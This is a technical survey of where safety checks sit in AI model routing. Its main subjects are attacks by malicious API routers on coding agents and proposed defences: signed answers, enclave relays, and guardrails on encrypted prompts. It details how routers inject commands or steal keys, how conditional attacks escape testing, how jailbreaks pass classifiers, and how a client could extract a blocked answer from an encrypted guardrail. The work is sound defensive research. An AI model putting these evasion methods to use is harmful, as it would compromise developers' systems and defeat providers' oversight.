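On a phone, the weakest model that a request can reach may run on hardware the user owns. Apple (2025) described two models for Apple Intelligence. One has about 3 billion weights and runs on the device, and the other is larger and runs on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's enclave-based cloud. Apple compressed the phone's model to 2 bits per weight and reported effects ranging from a 4.6% drop on a mathematics test to a 1.5% gain on a test of general knowledge. These tests didn't measure how compression affected refusals.

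App developers can use the on-device model directly, without a router. Apple gives them a toolkit for training adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that teach the model new skills. Further training can weaken a model's refusals. But Apple says the model isn't designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge, so its harmful answers may be of little use. Apple can therefore tolerate weaker refusals on the phone than on the server.

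If the phone decides where requests go, its owner may be able to override that decision. The server should run its full checks on every request it receives, because a tampered phone could skip its own filter and send the request on as if it had passed.

### Three places for the check

A provider can attach a check to each model, put one check before the choice of model, or put a shared check after it. The table returns to the original example and adds a guardrail that stops 90% of the harmful requests or answers that would otherwise get through. It assumes that the guardrail's mistakes are unrelated to the models'.

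| Where the guardrail sits | Harmful requests answered, ordinary traffic | Harmful requests answered, user picks the lax model |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.6% | 20% |
| On the careful model only | 14.1% | 20% |
| On the lax model only | 2.0% | 2% |
| Before or after the choice, for both models | 1.5% | 2% |

Adding guardrails only to the careful model achieves almost nothing, though a provider may be tempted to start there because that model is usually its newest and most capable. All the guardrails would probably perform worse in practice than in the table, since a jailbreak that gets past a model may also get past a classifier.

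A provider can attach a separate check to each model and fit it to that model's abilities, as Anthropic does, but it then has to maintain a check for every model it still offers, including old ones. A check that runs before the service chooses a model covers all the models at once and can stop a request before any of them runs. But it reads only the request, so it can miss harm that appears only in the answer.

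A service can run the same check on every model's answers before users receive them, so changing which model the router picks doesn't avoid the check. The service has to hold text back until the check finishes, which delays the answer. For severe misuse, this is the best minimum protection, with stricter checks on the models whose answers could do the most damage.

OpenAI combines general and model-specific safeguards. Some risky requests to its stronger models trigger additional checks that slow the answer, and OpenAI may offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model without those checks. OpenAI says its other safeguards still apply after the switch. A common check has to cover every route to a model, including the API and older models in the menu. If users can reach the lax model by any route without the check, the last column of the table returns to 20%.

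## Third-party API routers that can read and rewrite an agent's commands

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that an API router can read every request and answer in plain text, because the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. The router can therefore rewrite a command after the provider's safety checks have approved it. Stricter certificate checks don't prevent this, because they only confirm that the agent has reached the router the developer chose.

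In prompt injection, by contrast, someone plants instructions in a file or web page that lead the model itself to produce the harmful command. A better-trained model might ignore the instructions, and a filter at the provider might catch the command. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* points out that a hostile router doesn't need the model to produce anything harmful. The router adds the harmful command after the model and the filter have run, so both may work correctly and still not stop it.

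*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) is the first systematic study of these routers. It defines two main attacks. In payload injection, the router rewrites a tool call but keeps its format valid, so the agent accepts it. In secret exfiltration, the router copies passwords and keys from the traffic without changing it, so the developer sees no sign of the theft. The paper also describes two variants of payload injection that are harder to notice. One changes which software package an install command fetches, and the other tampers with tool calls only under certain conditions.

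### Tests of 428 routers

Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free routers from public communities. Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, explains how they tested each one:

1. They registered an account with the router and obtained a key.
2. They connected a coding agent to the router inside a sandbox. They gave the agent ordinary programming tasks, which led it to run commands, install packages and change files.
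3. They executed every tool call that came back, while the sandbox recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed the suspicious executions and classified each as harmless rewriting, possibly malicious or confirmed malicious.

The researchers also let the routers see AWS cloud credentials that they had planted and were monitoring, and the key to an Ethereum wallet. They counted a router as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into an attacker-controlled command or package.

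| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Injected code only under certain conditions (included above) | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

One of the two conditional routers attacked only after an initial series of requests. The other attacked only sessions that ran commands without asking for approval, and only on certain kinds of project. A developer who tried either one briefly could easily have concluded it was safe. The researchers may have missed other routers whose conditions their tests never met. The credential counts are also minimums, because a router that stores a stolen key without using it goes undetected.

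The figures give little reason to trust paid routers more than free ones. One in 28 paid routers is 3.6%, compared with 2% of the free routers, and one case in a sample of 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 18%. No paid router used the planted credentials, but a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time even if paid routers did so as often as free ones.

The sample also doesn't represent routers in general. Crosley notes that most of the free routers use one of two open-source templates and most of the sample comes from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. The researchers did not test enterprise or invitation-only routers, or well-known ones such as OpenRouter and LiteLLM. The study is good evidence that some cheap public routers attack their users, but its 2% rate is weak evidence about routers run by employers.

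### Honest routers that pass traffic to others

An honest router operator can still expose users, because routers often buy access from other routers. Crosley repeats the study's example of a developer who buys access from a Taobao reseller. The reseller gets that access from an aggregator, which reaches the model's host through OpenRouter. Every party in this chain can read and change the traffic, but the developer knows only the reseller.

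Liu and colleagues ran two experiments on how traffic ends up with strangers. In one, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people then generated 100 million tokens with the key, and anyone holding that traffic could have read more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key.

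In the other experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys on 20 web domains and 20 IP addresses. The decoys received over 40,000 unauthorised access attempts and later became part of routes that carried real users' traffic. The decoys processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines. The researchers could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so even a crude injection would have worked. That share may be unusually high because the sample includes only people whose traffic reached insecure relays.

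Shared keys also weaken protection against misuse. The provider still screens every prompt, but when many people share one key, it can't tell which of them sent a harmful request. Blocking the key cuts off everyone who depends on it.

### What coding agents do with an altered command

Liu and colleagues built a router called Mine and used it to attack four agents: OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. None of the agents checked whether the response matched what the provider had sent. According to Crosley, the altered tool calls arrived in a valid format in 100% of the plain injections and 99.6% of the package substitutions. These figures don't show that the commands would have run, because a permission prompt or a sandbox might have stopped them.

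A July 2026 study, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, followed the altered commands through to execution. It tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode on three real bug-fixing tasks, using 400 hand-written malicious tool calls. The researchers recorded an honest run of each task, then replayed it with one malicious call inserted at a random turn. This kept the model's other answers fixed, so they could attribute differences in behaviour to the insertion. Each configuration had 1,200 runs, one for every combination of task and malicious call.

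In the study's tests, no agent blocked any malicious calls in any of its built-in modes. Claude Code's plan mode, for example, is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through an instruction in the model's prompt. That instruction has no effect on the router's command, which doesn't come from the model. Modes with automatic review also failed. The agents send their review requests through the same router, which can tamper with those requests too.

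Developers might not notice the attack from the results, because the insertions lowered the share of tasks completed by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points across the models the researchers tested with Claude Code.

The study left out modes where a person approves each command, so it doesn't show that careful approval is useless. It covered only three tasks and ran each combination once. The exact rate of zero may not hold for agents with stricter controls, but the explanation for it applies to any agent that executes every valid command it receives.

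### Checks on the developer's machine

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that a developer can install without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks commands that download from domains, or install packages, outside an approved list. It is meant to fail closed. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. A transparency log keeps a record of all traffic that nobody can edit later. Crosley gives the results, which come from synthetic commands rather than real attacks:

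| Defence | Plain injection | Package substitution | Conditional injection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Transparency log | Record only | Record only | Record only | None |

The gate is the best of the three against careless attackers. Its false positives were all installer downloads from legitimate sites missing from the list. But it failed on every sample when the researchers simulated an attacker who knew about it, because such an attacker can keep the harmful content within what the list allows.

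Even without an informed attacker, the gate's perfect score depends on the kind of command. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* tested a similar list of approved domains and packages on Claude Code, and the list blocked 31% to 44% of malicious calls. Of the 400 calls, 123 created or edited files. These contain no download address or install command to check, so even a perfect list could have blocked at most 69%. A bug planted in auth.ts would pass for the same reason. Between 30% and 44% of the calls the list blocked were harmless.

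A gate can also fail open by accident. Crosley warns that if a Claude Code hook crashes or times out, the tool call goes through the normal permission process, which lets it run in an auto-approved session. A mistyped path in the settings disables the hook without warning. Developers should write the hook to deny anything it can't interpret, and confirm at the start of a session that it runs.

Anomaly screening produces too many false alarms to block commands automatically, so it is more useful for deciding which commands a person should review. In a session with 99 ordinary tool calls and one plain injection, it would raise six or seven false alarms and catch the injection 89% of the time. When the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives, it caught 43.5% of plain injections and almost no package substitutions.

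The July 2026 study tested a more capable screen, a separate model that judges each call in light of the task. It blocked 39% to 64% of malicious calls, depending on the reviewing model and the style of attack. Most reviewers did better when the router replaced the whole answer than when it kept the model's real work and added a command. The connection to the reviewer must be direct, as it was in the study, because a reviewer behind the same router is under the attacker's control. But Claude Code's rules for when to request a review never sent file edits to any reviewer, so a better reviewing model alone wouldn't have caught malicious edits.

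After an attack, the log can show which sessions and credentials passed through a router, but it doesn't prevent attacks. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes. The developer should remove secrets from the log and store it where the router can't reach it. Comparing the log with the provider's records could reveal a rewritten command, but the provider's customer is usually the router, not the developer.

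None of these defences can prove that an answer came from the provider. If the router replaces the model's `npm test` with a command that installs a package, the laptop receives the same text as it would if the model had requested that installation itself. A check that reads only this text can assess whether the command is acceptable, but it cannot determine who wrote it. A developer with a copy of an open model could replay the answer to check it, as a client can with a hosted model. For a secret model, the evidence has to come from something else, such as a provider's signature or an attested relay.

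### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can compromise an honest operator's router by changing its software. LiteLLM is an open-source router that many companies run themselves. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

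In version 1.82.7, the malicious code was in the file that runs the router, so it could also have rewritten answers. The published investigations describe credential theft and don't mention rewritten answers. In version 1.82.8, the malicious code ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

PyPI traces the malicious releases to an exposed publishing token. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* instead attributes the compromise to dependency confusion, in which a build system fetches an attacker's public package in place of a private one with the same name. Crosley notes that the paper by Liu and colleagues does the same. This explanation is almost certainly wrong because, as Datadog Security Labs points out, the attackers compromised the real packages rather than publishing fakes.

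In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), write that their build system ran the security scanner Trivy without pinning it to a specific version and stored the publishing credentials where any build step could read them. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy took the credentials. Snyk also blames Trivy in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*.

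However, Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* examined a sample of build logs from 19 to 24 March and found only a clean version of Trivy. Boost's working hypothesis is still that the compromise came through Trivy, perhaps from a bad copy that a developer or another build job downloaded elsewhere, but it could not confirm the route. There is strong evidence that attackers used stolen publishing credentials, and Trivy is the probable source.

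The accounts also disagree on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, PyPI at 2 hours 32 minutes and Snyk at about three hours. PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and received its first report only after 1 hour 19 minutes. The number of victims is harder to establish. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes its figure from the security company CloudSEK, which describes it as a reconstruction of who was exposed and says it needs independent verification.

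Attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool in May. Staff noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to gain control of LiteLLM's code repositories, and on 21 October LiteLLM's own release system published a malicious version. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports roughly 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

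The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the whole router, because its build used fixed versions. LiteLLM then started signing its container images so that users could check where they came from. In October, the malicious release reached the container registries as well. These signatures offer little protection when the attacker controls the release system that produces them.

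Waiting before installing new versions would have worked better. Both malicious releases were on PyPI for less than three hours, so the three-day delay PyPI gives as an example would have avoided them. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version.

Delaying an update that fixes a security flaw leaves the router vulnerable for longer. Crosley describes a flaw, fixed in August 2026, that let any authenticated user of a LiteLLM router make it send its provider keys to an address the user chose. Companies that run their own router should therefore delay ordinary updates but install security fixes as soon as they have verified them.

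## Two repairs for routers: provider signatures and attested relays

A filter on the developer's machine can check a command but can't verify who wrote it. A provider could solve this by signing its answers, so that the machine can detect any changes made by a router. Alternatively, a router's operator could run the part that reads traffic inside an enclave, where even the operator can't read or change it.

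### What the provider has to sign

To use digital signatures, the provider keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. It computes a hash of its answer, a short value that changes if any character changes, and signs the hash with the private key. The laptop hashes the answer it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. A router can still alter the answer, but it can't produce a valid signature for the new text. The harness should run a tool call only after the signature check succeeds.

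A router can exploit anything the signature doesn't cover, so it has to cover at least five things:

- **The tool's name and arguments.** Otherwise the router can replace `npm test` with another command.
- **The model's name.** Otherwise the router can send the request to a cheap model and present the signed answer as an expensive model's work.
- **The finish reason.** This field gives the reason the model stopped, such as a tool call or a length limit. If it is unsigned, the router can present a cut-off answer as a complete one.
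- **The request.** Otherwise the router can send the provider a different prompt, such as an instruction to call the shell tool with a hostile command, and deliver the genuine signed reply to the developer.
- **A fresh number that the laptop picks for each request.** Otherwise the router can store a signed answer and replay it when the developer repeats a request.

Signing takes very little computation. In tests reported in *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the provider took 3.84 milliseconds to sign a fresh number, the model's name, the request and the response together. The client took 2.47 milliseconds to check the signature, which added about 150 bytes.

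### How AEX ties an answer to a request

In *AEX*, Guan (2026) sets out a full protocol for model APIs that exchange JSON, a common text format for structured data. It works as follows:

1. The harness adds a field to its request that asks for a signature. The field can contain a fresh number and mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't sign should return an error.
2. The provider puts the request into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and hashes it together with the fresh number.
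3. The provider generates the answer and hashes the entire response object.
4. It signs a record containing both hashes and attaches the record to the response.
5. The harness recomputes both hashes from what it sent and what it received. It accepts the answer only if they match and the signature belongs to a provider it trusts.

The second hash covers the whole response object, so the tool's name, its arguments and the finish reason need no special treatment. The harness must reject unsigned answers itself, because a dishonest router can delete the field from step 1 before forwarding the request.

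Honest routers also change requests, for example by adding an identifier for tracing. AEX therefore lets the client choose whether the hash covers the whole request, all but the fields it lists, or only the fields it lists. The last option also records which listed fields were absent, so if the harness lists the tools field but sends no tools, a router can't add one unnoticed.

### Streaming and format conversion

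Providers usually stream an answer in small chunks while the model is still writing, so a signature over the whole answer arrives only at the end. AEX links the chunks into a chain. Let Hᵢ be the hash of chunk i and its position, and let the starting value c₀ be a hash that depends on the request. Each chunk then updates the chain:

cᵢ = SHA-256(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two values. The provider signs the last value, cₙ. If a router changes, drops, adds or reorders a chunk, the laptop computes a different cₙ and the signature check fails.

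The harness can display text as it arrives, but it must hold each tool call until a signature covers it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* warns that a coding agent may act on an early chunk before the response is complete, so a check at the end can come too late. AEX lets the provider sign intermediate values of the chain as checkpoints. With a checkpoint after each complete tool call, the harness could start one call while the model is still writing the next.

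Format conversion is a harder problem. Many routers translate between providers' formats so that developers can switch models without changing their programs, but a translated response no longer matches the provider's signature. AEX handles this with signed receipts. The provider signs a hash of the original response, and the router signs a statement linking that hash to the hash of the translated response. The harness can check that the receipts connect, but it doesn't see the original response.

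Guan acknowledges that a receipt doesn't prove the translation was correct. A dishonest router could translate `npm test` into a hostile command and sign the receipt, so a client that accepts a router's receipts puts that router back into the trusted computing base. It would be safer for the router to pass the original through and for the laptop to translate it after checking the signature.

Guan tested a prototype of AEX on a single machine with a simulated provider. The prototype passed 60 automated tests, including some with altered or truncated answers, and verification took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. These tests show only that the protocol can work in software.

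### Whether any provider signs its answers

No major provider appears to have signed its text answers by late 2026. In April, Liu and colleagues wrote that no provider enforced cryptographic integrity between the client and the model. According to Crosley, Liu and colleagues proposed a response envelope that the provider signs. In October, Yao and colleagues still had to assume that providers would sign. They argue that providers have reason to sign because a signature protects their reputation when a router passes off another model's answer as theirs. They also cite C2PA, a standard for signed records of a media file's origin, which OpenAI uses for images made in ChatGPT.

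A signature also doesn't protect secrets in the request. It wouldn't have stopped the routers that used the credentials Liu and colleagues planted, because a router can copy credentials without changing the reply. *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, proposes that OpenAI and Anthropic sign their replies and let users encrypt prompts with the provider's public key, so that the relay couldn't read them. The thread closed automatically after 22 hours and contains no reply from OpenAI.

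### AEGIS confines the plain text to an enclave

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a repair that needs nothing new from the provider. Its system, AEGIS, splits the router in two. A small relay inside an enclave handles the plain text. Customer accounts, billing and the choice of provider account stay on the operator's ordinary host, which the design treats as hostile. A session works like this:

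1. Before first use, the developer, or a coding agent acting for the developer, reads the relay's published source code, builds it, and records the fingerprint of the result. The operator must also have entered the release in a public log, so it can't secretly give one customer a different version.
2. At the start of a session, a small program on the laptop sends the enclave a fresh number. The enclave returns an attestation containing that number, the fingerprint of its code, and a hash of the certificate for the current encrypted connection.
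3. The laptop's program compares all three with what it expects. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
4. The laptop releases the request over the encrypted connection, which ends inside the enclave.
5. The enclave asks the host which provider account to use. The host answers with a provider's name and a credential, but it can't supply a network address. The enclave takes the address from a fixed list in its own code.
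6. The enclave forwards the request's body unchanged and streams the answer back unchanged. For billing, the host receives only usage data such as token counts, status and response time.

Without the certificate hash in step 2, the host could fetch a valid attestation from a real enclave but terminate the laptop's encrypted connection itself and read everything sent over it.

The order of steps 3 and 4 protects secrets. If a client checks the enclave only after sending its request, a dishonest router may already have copied the developer's keys. The verified connection also protects each chunk as it arrives, so an agent that acts on an early chunk doesn't have to wait for a final signature.

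### How AEGIS performed

In the evaluation, all four attacks that Liu and colleagues had defined succeeded against an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS, because the host holds only encrypted data and has no command to rewrite. Attempts to redirect a request to the attacker's own server also failed.

The protection depends on the relay's 851 lines of code. A broader count gives 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the closest open-source gateway that runs in an enclave. A person can read 851 lines in a day, so the relay comes much closer than most routers to Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to analyse completely. But that count excludes the toolkit and base system that run alongside the relay in the enclave, which are shared with other projects and also need to be audited.

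The researchers planted ten faults in copies of the code to test whether coding agents could do the audit. Claude Code found all ten. Codex found eight, missing a mismatch between a destination's host and path, and a case where the host controlled the model named in the request. Neither agent raised a false alarm on the clean version.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. An auditor that catches only 74% of faults would find all ten about one time in twenty, and a malicious operator would hide a fault more carefully than a researcher who plants one for a test. A developer who uses a coding agent for the audit should also connect the agent directly to its model provider, so that the router under audit can't rewrite the verdict.

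With a local stand-in for the provider, AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same relay code outside an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave and the check on the laptop account for the other 2.0 milliseconds. Opening a session took another 12 milliseconds. Larger requests took longer, at 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 for 4 megabytes. Requests to three real services took about a second, and all 300 succeeded. A developer would hardly notice the delay, even late in a long session when the agent's requests are larger.

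### What AEGIS leaves exposed

AEGIS assumes that the provider and its model can be trusted and that the enclave's hardware works as specified. It does not cover physical attacks on the chip or attacks that infer secrets from its timing or power use. It also relies on the public certificate system to identify the provider, so an attacker with a fraudulent certificate could impersonate the provider.

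The host can still see the length and timing of the encrypted messages. This matters most for streamed answers, because the sizes of successive chunks can reveal the length of each token. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* cites earlier work that reconstructed text from such patterns. It notes that a router's operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper, because the operator sees every message and can use its own accounts to generate training data. The relay could pad every chunk to a standard size, and the host couldn't turn the padding off. The AEGIS prototype doesn't do this, so for now it protects the wording of an answer less well than a password in a request.

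The operator also owns the account at the provider. If the provider lets account holders view past conversations, the operator could read the ones the enclave had hidden from it. The developer would need a way to turn off storage of conversations in the request itself, which the relay would forward unchanged.

An enclave would have limited the damage from the LiteLLM compromises. Encryption would have kept malware on the host from reading users' traffic, and a changed relay would have failed the fingerprint check. But AEGIS stores the provider credentials on the host, so the malware could still have stolen those.

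Chains of routers are a bigger problem, because AEGIS protects the developer only if the relay forwards traffic directly to a provider on its fixed list. If a reseller forwards traffic to another router, the protection ends there unless that router also runs in an enclave. The paper suggests that each relay could require an attestation from the next, but the prototype supports only one relay. By contrast, the laptop can check a provider's signature after any number of routers, as long as none of them translates the answer.

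### Gateways that choose the provider or rewrite the prompt

AEGIS never changes a request, so it can't translate formats or replace one model with another when a service fails. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) describes an enclave gateway that can switch providers under rules the client sets. Each request comes with a contract that lists the prices, the acceptable providers, models and network addresses, and the failures that justify a switch. The enclave follows only instructions that both the contract and the operator's policy allow.

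Suppose the contract requires the gateway to start with provider A and use B only if A times out. When the request ends, the enclave signs a record of every attempt, the tokens used, the charge and a hash of the full answer. If the gateway went straight to B because B was cheaper, or left the failed attempt at A out of the record, the client's check fails. Wang and Tian advise applications to wait for this record before taking an irreversible action that depends on a complete answer.

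The record proves which provider the enclave contacted and which model it requested, but not which model the provider ran, so a provider could secretly substitute a smaller one without being detected. AEX has the same limit, and a client would need replay or some other evidence from the provider to verify which model ran. The record can also leak information, because the operator can see its hashes and could test a guess about a short, predictable prompt by hashing the guess and comparing.

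When handling one request at a time, the design added 0.442 milliseconds to an ordinary gateway's 95th-percentile delay. That test ran on a single computer without an enclave, so the result isn't comparable with the AEGIS figure. Wang and Tian also completed 30 live requests through an enclave on Amazon's cloud. The contracts for those requests each allowed only one provider, so they tested switching between providers only outside the enclave. The added flexibility also means more code to audit, because the enclave has to interpret contracts, build each provider's request and calculate charges.

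Yao and colleagues achieve something similar without an enclave, for routers that keep their selection method and added prompts secret. An independent auditor reviews both in advance. For each request, the router produces zero-knowledge proofs that it chose an eligible model and added only approved text to the user's messages. The provider's signature ties the answer to that request. The proofs took an average of 21.92 seconds for the model choice and 4.24 seconds for the added text, but the router can compute them while the model is answering. The user waited an extra 4.08 seconds per turn, or 0.11 seconds if the router chose a model only once per conversation. The delay is tolerable in a long conversation, but the method can't work until providers start signing their answers.

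### Who would have to adopt each repair

| | Provider signature (AEX) | AEGIS | Wang and Tian's gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposes or prevents an altered command | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hides the request from the router's operator | No | Yes, except size and timing | Yes, except size, timing and the record |
| Lets the router translate formats | Only if the client trusts the router's receipts | No | Yes, inside the enclave |
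| Who has to adopt it, besides the client | The provider | The router's operator | The router's operator |
| Whom the client must trust, besides the provider | Nobody, unless it accepts receipts | The hardware's maker and the enclave's code | The hardware's maker and the enclave's code |

A provider signature is the better repair for protecting commands because it adds no new party to trust. The developer already has to trust the provider, which writes the answer. With AEGIS, the developer must also trust the maker of the enclave hardware (Amazon, for the prototype) and whoever wrote the code that runs inside the enclave. But only an enclave protects the request, and a router can adopt one without waiting for the provider.

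The two repairs would work well together because AEGIS forwards answers unchanged, so a provider's signature would still be valid when it reached the laptop. With both in place, an attacker who broke into the enclave could read the traffic but couldn't alter an answer without detection. Until providers sign their answers, developers who don't need a router can avoid the problem by connecting directly to the provider.

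*Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that detection alone can't solve the router problem and that a defence must suit the incentives of users, routers and providers. It combines existing techniques in phases, each meant to benefit its adopters immediately, and implements a version compatible with LiteLLM. Phasing makes sense because nobody would have a reason to adopt the scheme first if it helped only after every provider had joined.

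An employer that runs its own router, or a commercial service with a reputation to protect, gains from an enclave because it limits the harm that a dishonest employee or a poisoned update can do. A reseller that profits from swapping models or stealing keys will refuse to use one. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* treats attestation as a way for customers to tell the two kinds of operator apart. This works only if customers insist on attestation, and people who buy the cheapest access on a marketplace may not. Providers have a weaker incentive than operators. Signing takes them little effort, but it would also make resold access more trustworthy, including from resellers they would rather shut down.

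Neither repair checks whether an answer is safe. If a prompt injection leads the model to request a hostile command, the provider will sign that command and the enclave will deliver it unchanged. The developer still needs a check before the command runs.

An enclave can even remove a check, because some employers run a router to log or filter what their staff send, and with AEGIS they could no longer read those prompts. They could put the filter inside the enclave, but the audit would take longer. The provider's own filters still receive the full prompt.

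## Safety checks computed on encrypted prompts

An attested relay hides a prompt from the router's operator, but the provider still reads it. Homomorphic encryption hides it from the provider too. The user's device encrypts the prompt, the provider's server runs the model on the encrypted data, and only the device can decrypt the answer. The provider's filters then no longer work unless they can also run on encrypted data.

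### How a server computes on data it can't read

Suppose a client wants a server to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. The client adds a secret 500 to the first and a secret 700 to the second, and sends 512 and 730. The server returns the sum, 1,242, and the client subtracts 1,200 to get 42. Real schemes use more complex mathematics, so the server can multiply as well as add, and one key can protect any number of values.

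Encrypted language models mostly use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext, or encrypted message. The server keeps the model's weights in the clear and computes on encrypted activations. Two restrictions make this slow:

- A ciphertext survives only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must refresh it, a step called bootstrapping. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, get 13 multiplications between refreshes, and each refresh takes 0.37 seconds on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip.
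- CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers. For anything else, such as an exponential or a comparison, the server has to use an approximation built from those operations, usually a polynomial.

### The client as the attacker

Research on encrypted inference has mostly treated the server as the threat. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn the prompt. *HE-Guardrail* (September 2026) also considers a client that sends jailbreaks.

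Against such a client, the provider loses its text filters, activation classifiers and any useful log, because the server can't read the prompt, activations or answer. Under split inference, the server at least receives unencrypted activations. Only the model's trained refusals remain when everything is encrypted, and jailbreaks can get past them.

Those refusals also depend on whether the client or the server picks each token. In several encrypted systems, the client decrypts the scores for the next token, chooses a token and sends it back encrypted. A dishonest client could start the answer with a harmful opening. Kanpak and Unat's server instead picks each token under encryption, without learning which one it picked. They found that leaving the choice to the client would save only 2.2% of the server's time, so a provider worried about misuse has little reason to allow it. HE-Guardrail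 also keeps the choice on the server.

### An encrypted verdict

HE-Guardrail works as follows:

1. The server runs the model and a guardrail on the encrypted request. The guardrail produces an encrypted score p, which is higher for harmless requests.
2. The server compares p with a threshold δ by computing g = (1 + sgn(p − δ))/2, where sgn is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The verdict g is therefore 1 for an allowed request and 0 for a blocked one.
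3. At each position in the answer, the server combines the model's token Y with the matching token R of a prepared refusal. It computes Z = gY + (1 − g)R and adds some noise.
4. The client decrypts Z and takes the token with the largest value.

Y and R are lists with one entry per vocabulary token, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Z equals Y when g is 1 and R when g is 0. The server performs the same operations in both cases, so it enforces the verdict without learning it.

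The noise is necessary because g is rarely exactly 0. A polynomial can only approximate the sudden jump in sgn, and CKKS adds small errors of its own. In the paper's example, the vocabulary has four tokens, the model's token is Y = (1, 0, 0, 0), the refusal token is R = (0, 0, 0, 1), and g = 0.01. Without noise, the client would decrypt

Z = (0.01, 0, 0, 0.99)

The largest value gives the refusal, but the client can use the 0.01 to identify the token that the server meant to suppress. It could recover the whole blocked answer this way, one position at a time.

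The server therefore adds a list of small random numbers, multiplied by 1 − g. With the random numbers (0.12, −0.08, 0.15, −0.05), the client gets approximately

Z = (0.13, −0.08, 0.15, 0.94)

The refusal still has the largest value, but the wrong token now has the second largest. When g is close to 1, the noise almost disappears and leaves the allowed answer intact.

Judging by the formula, a client might get around this protection in two ways, though neither is a reported attack. The client could send the same prompt many times and average the results, because the server draws new noise each time. With noise of about 0.1, about 2,500 repetitions would reduce it to 0.002, and the 0.01 would be detectable again. Encrypted inference is too slow today for that many repetitions. The client could also look for prompts that score very close to the threshold. At g = 0.4, the same random numbers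 give (0.47, −0.05, 0.09, 0.57), which still decodes to the refusal but clearly shows the suppressed token. A steeper approximation of sgn would make such prompts rarer but require more computation.

### Three guardrails compared

The paper tests three existing guardrails inside this scheme. One is Llama Guard, a separate model with 8 billion parameters that classifies the prompt. The server blocks the request if Llama Guard scores "unsafe" higher than "safe".

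JBShield compares the main model's activations at the last token of the prompt with two patterns, one typical of toxic requests and one typical of jailbreaks. It blocks the request if both match. The server prepares the patterns in advance from unencrypted examples.

GradSafe pairs the prompt with a fixed compliant reply and computes the gradient, which describes how the weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. Unsafe prompts tend to produce similar gradients. Computing the gradient for an encrypted prompt requires the server to run backpropagation under encryption.

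None of the three guardrails checks the model's answer. The paper leaves out guardrails that do, because they can start only after the model has finished its answer and would make an already slow response slower. This omission matters because some harm appears only in the answer.

The tests used Llama 3 8B on two NVIDIA H200 chips, with 2,215 jailbreak attempts from six attack families and 1,805 harmless prompts. The attack figures in the table weight each family equally.

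| | No guardrail | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that got a harmful answer | 11.0% | 7.1% | 11.0% | 10.8% |
| Attacks the guardrail let through | – | 38.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
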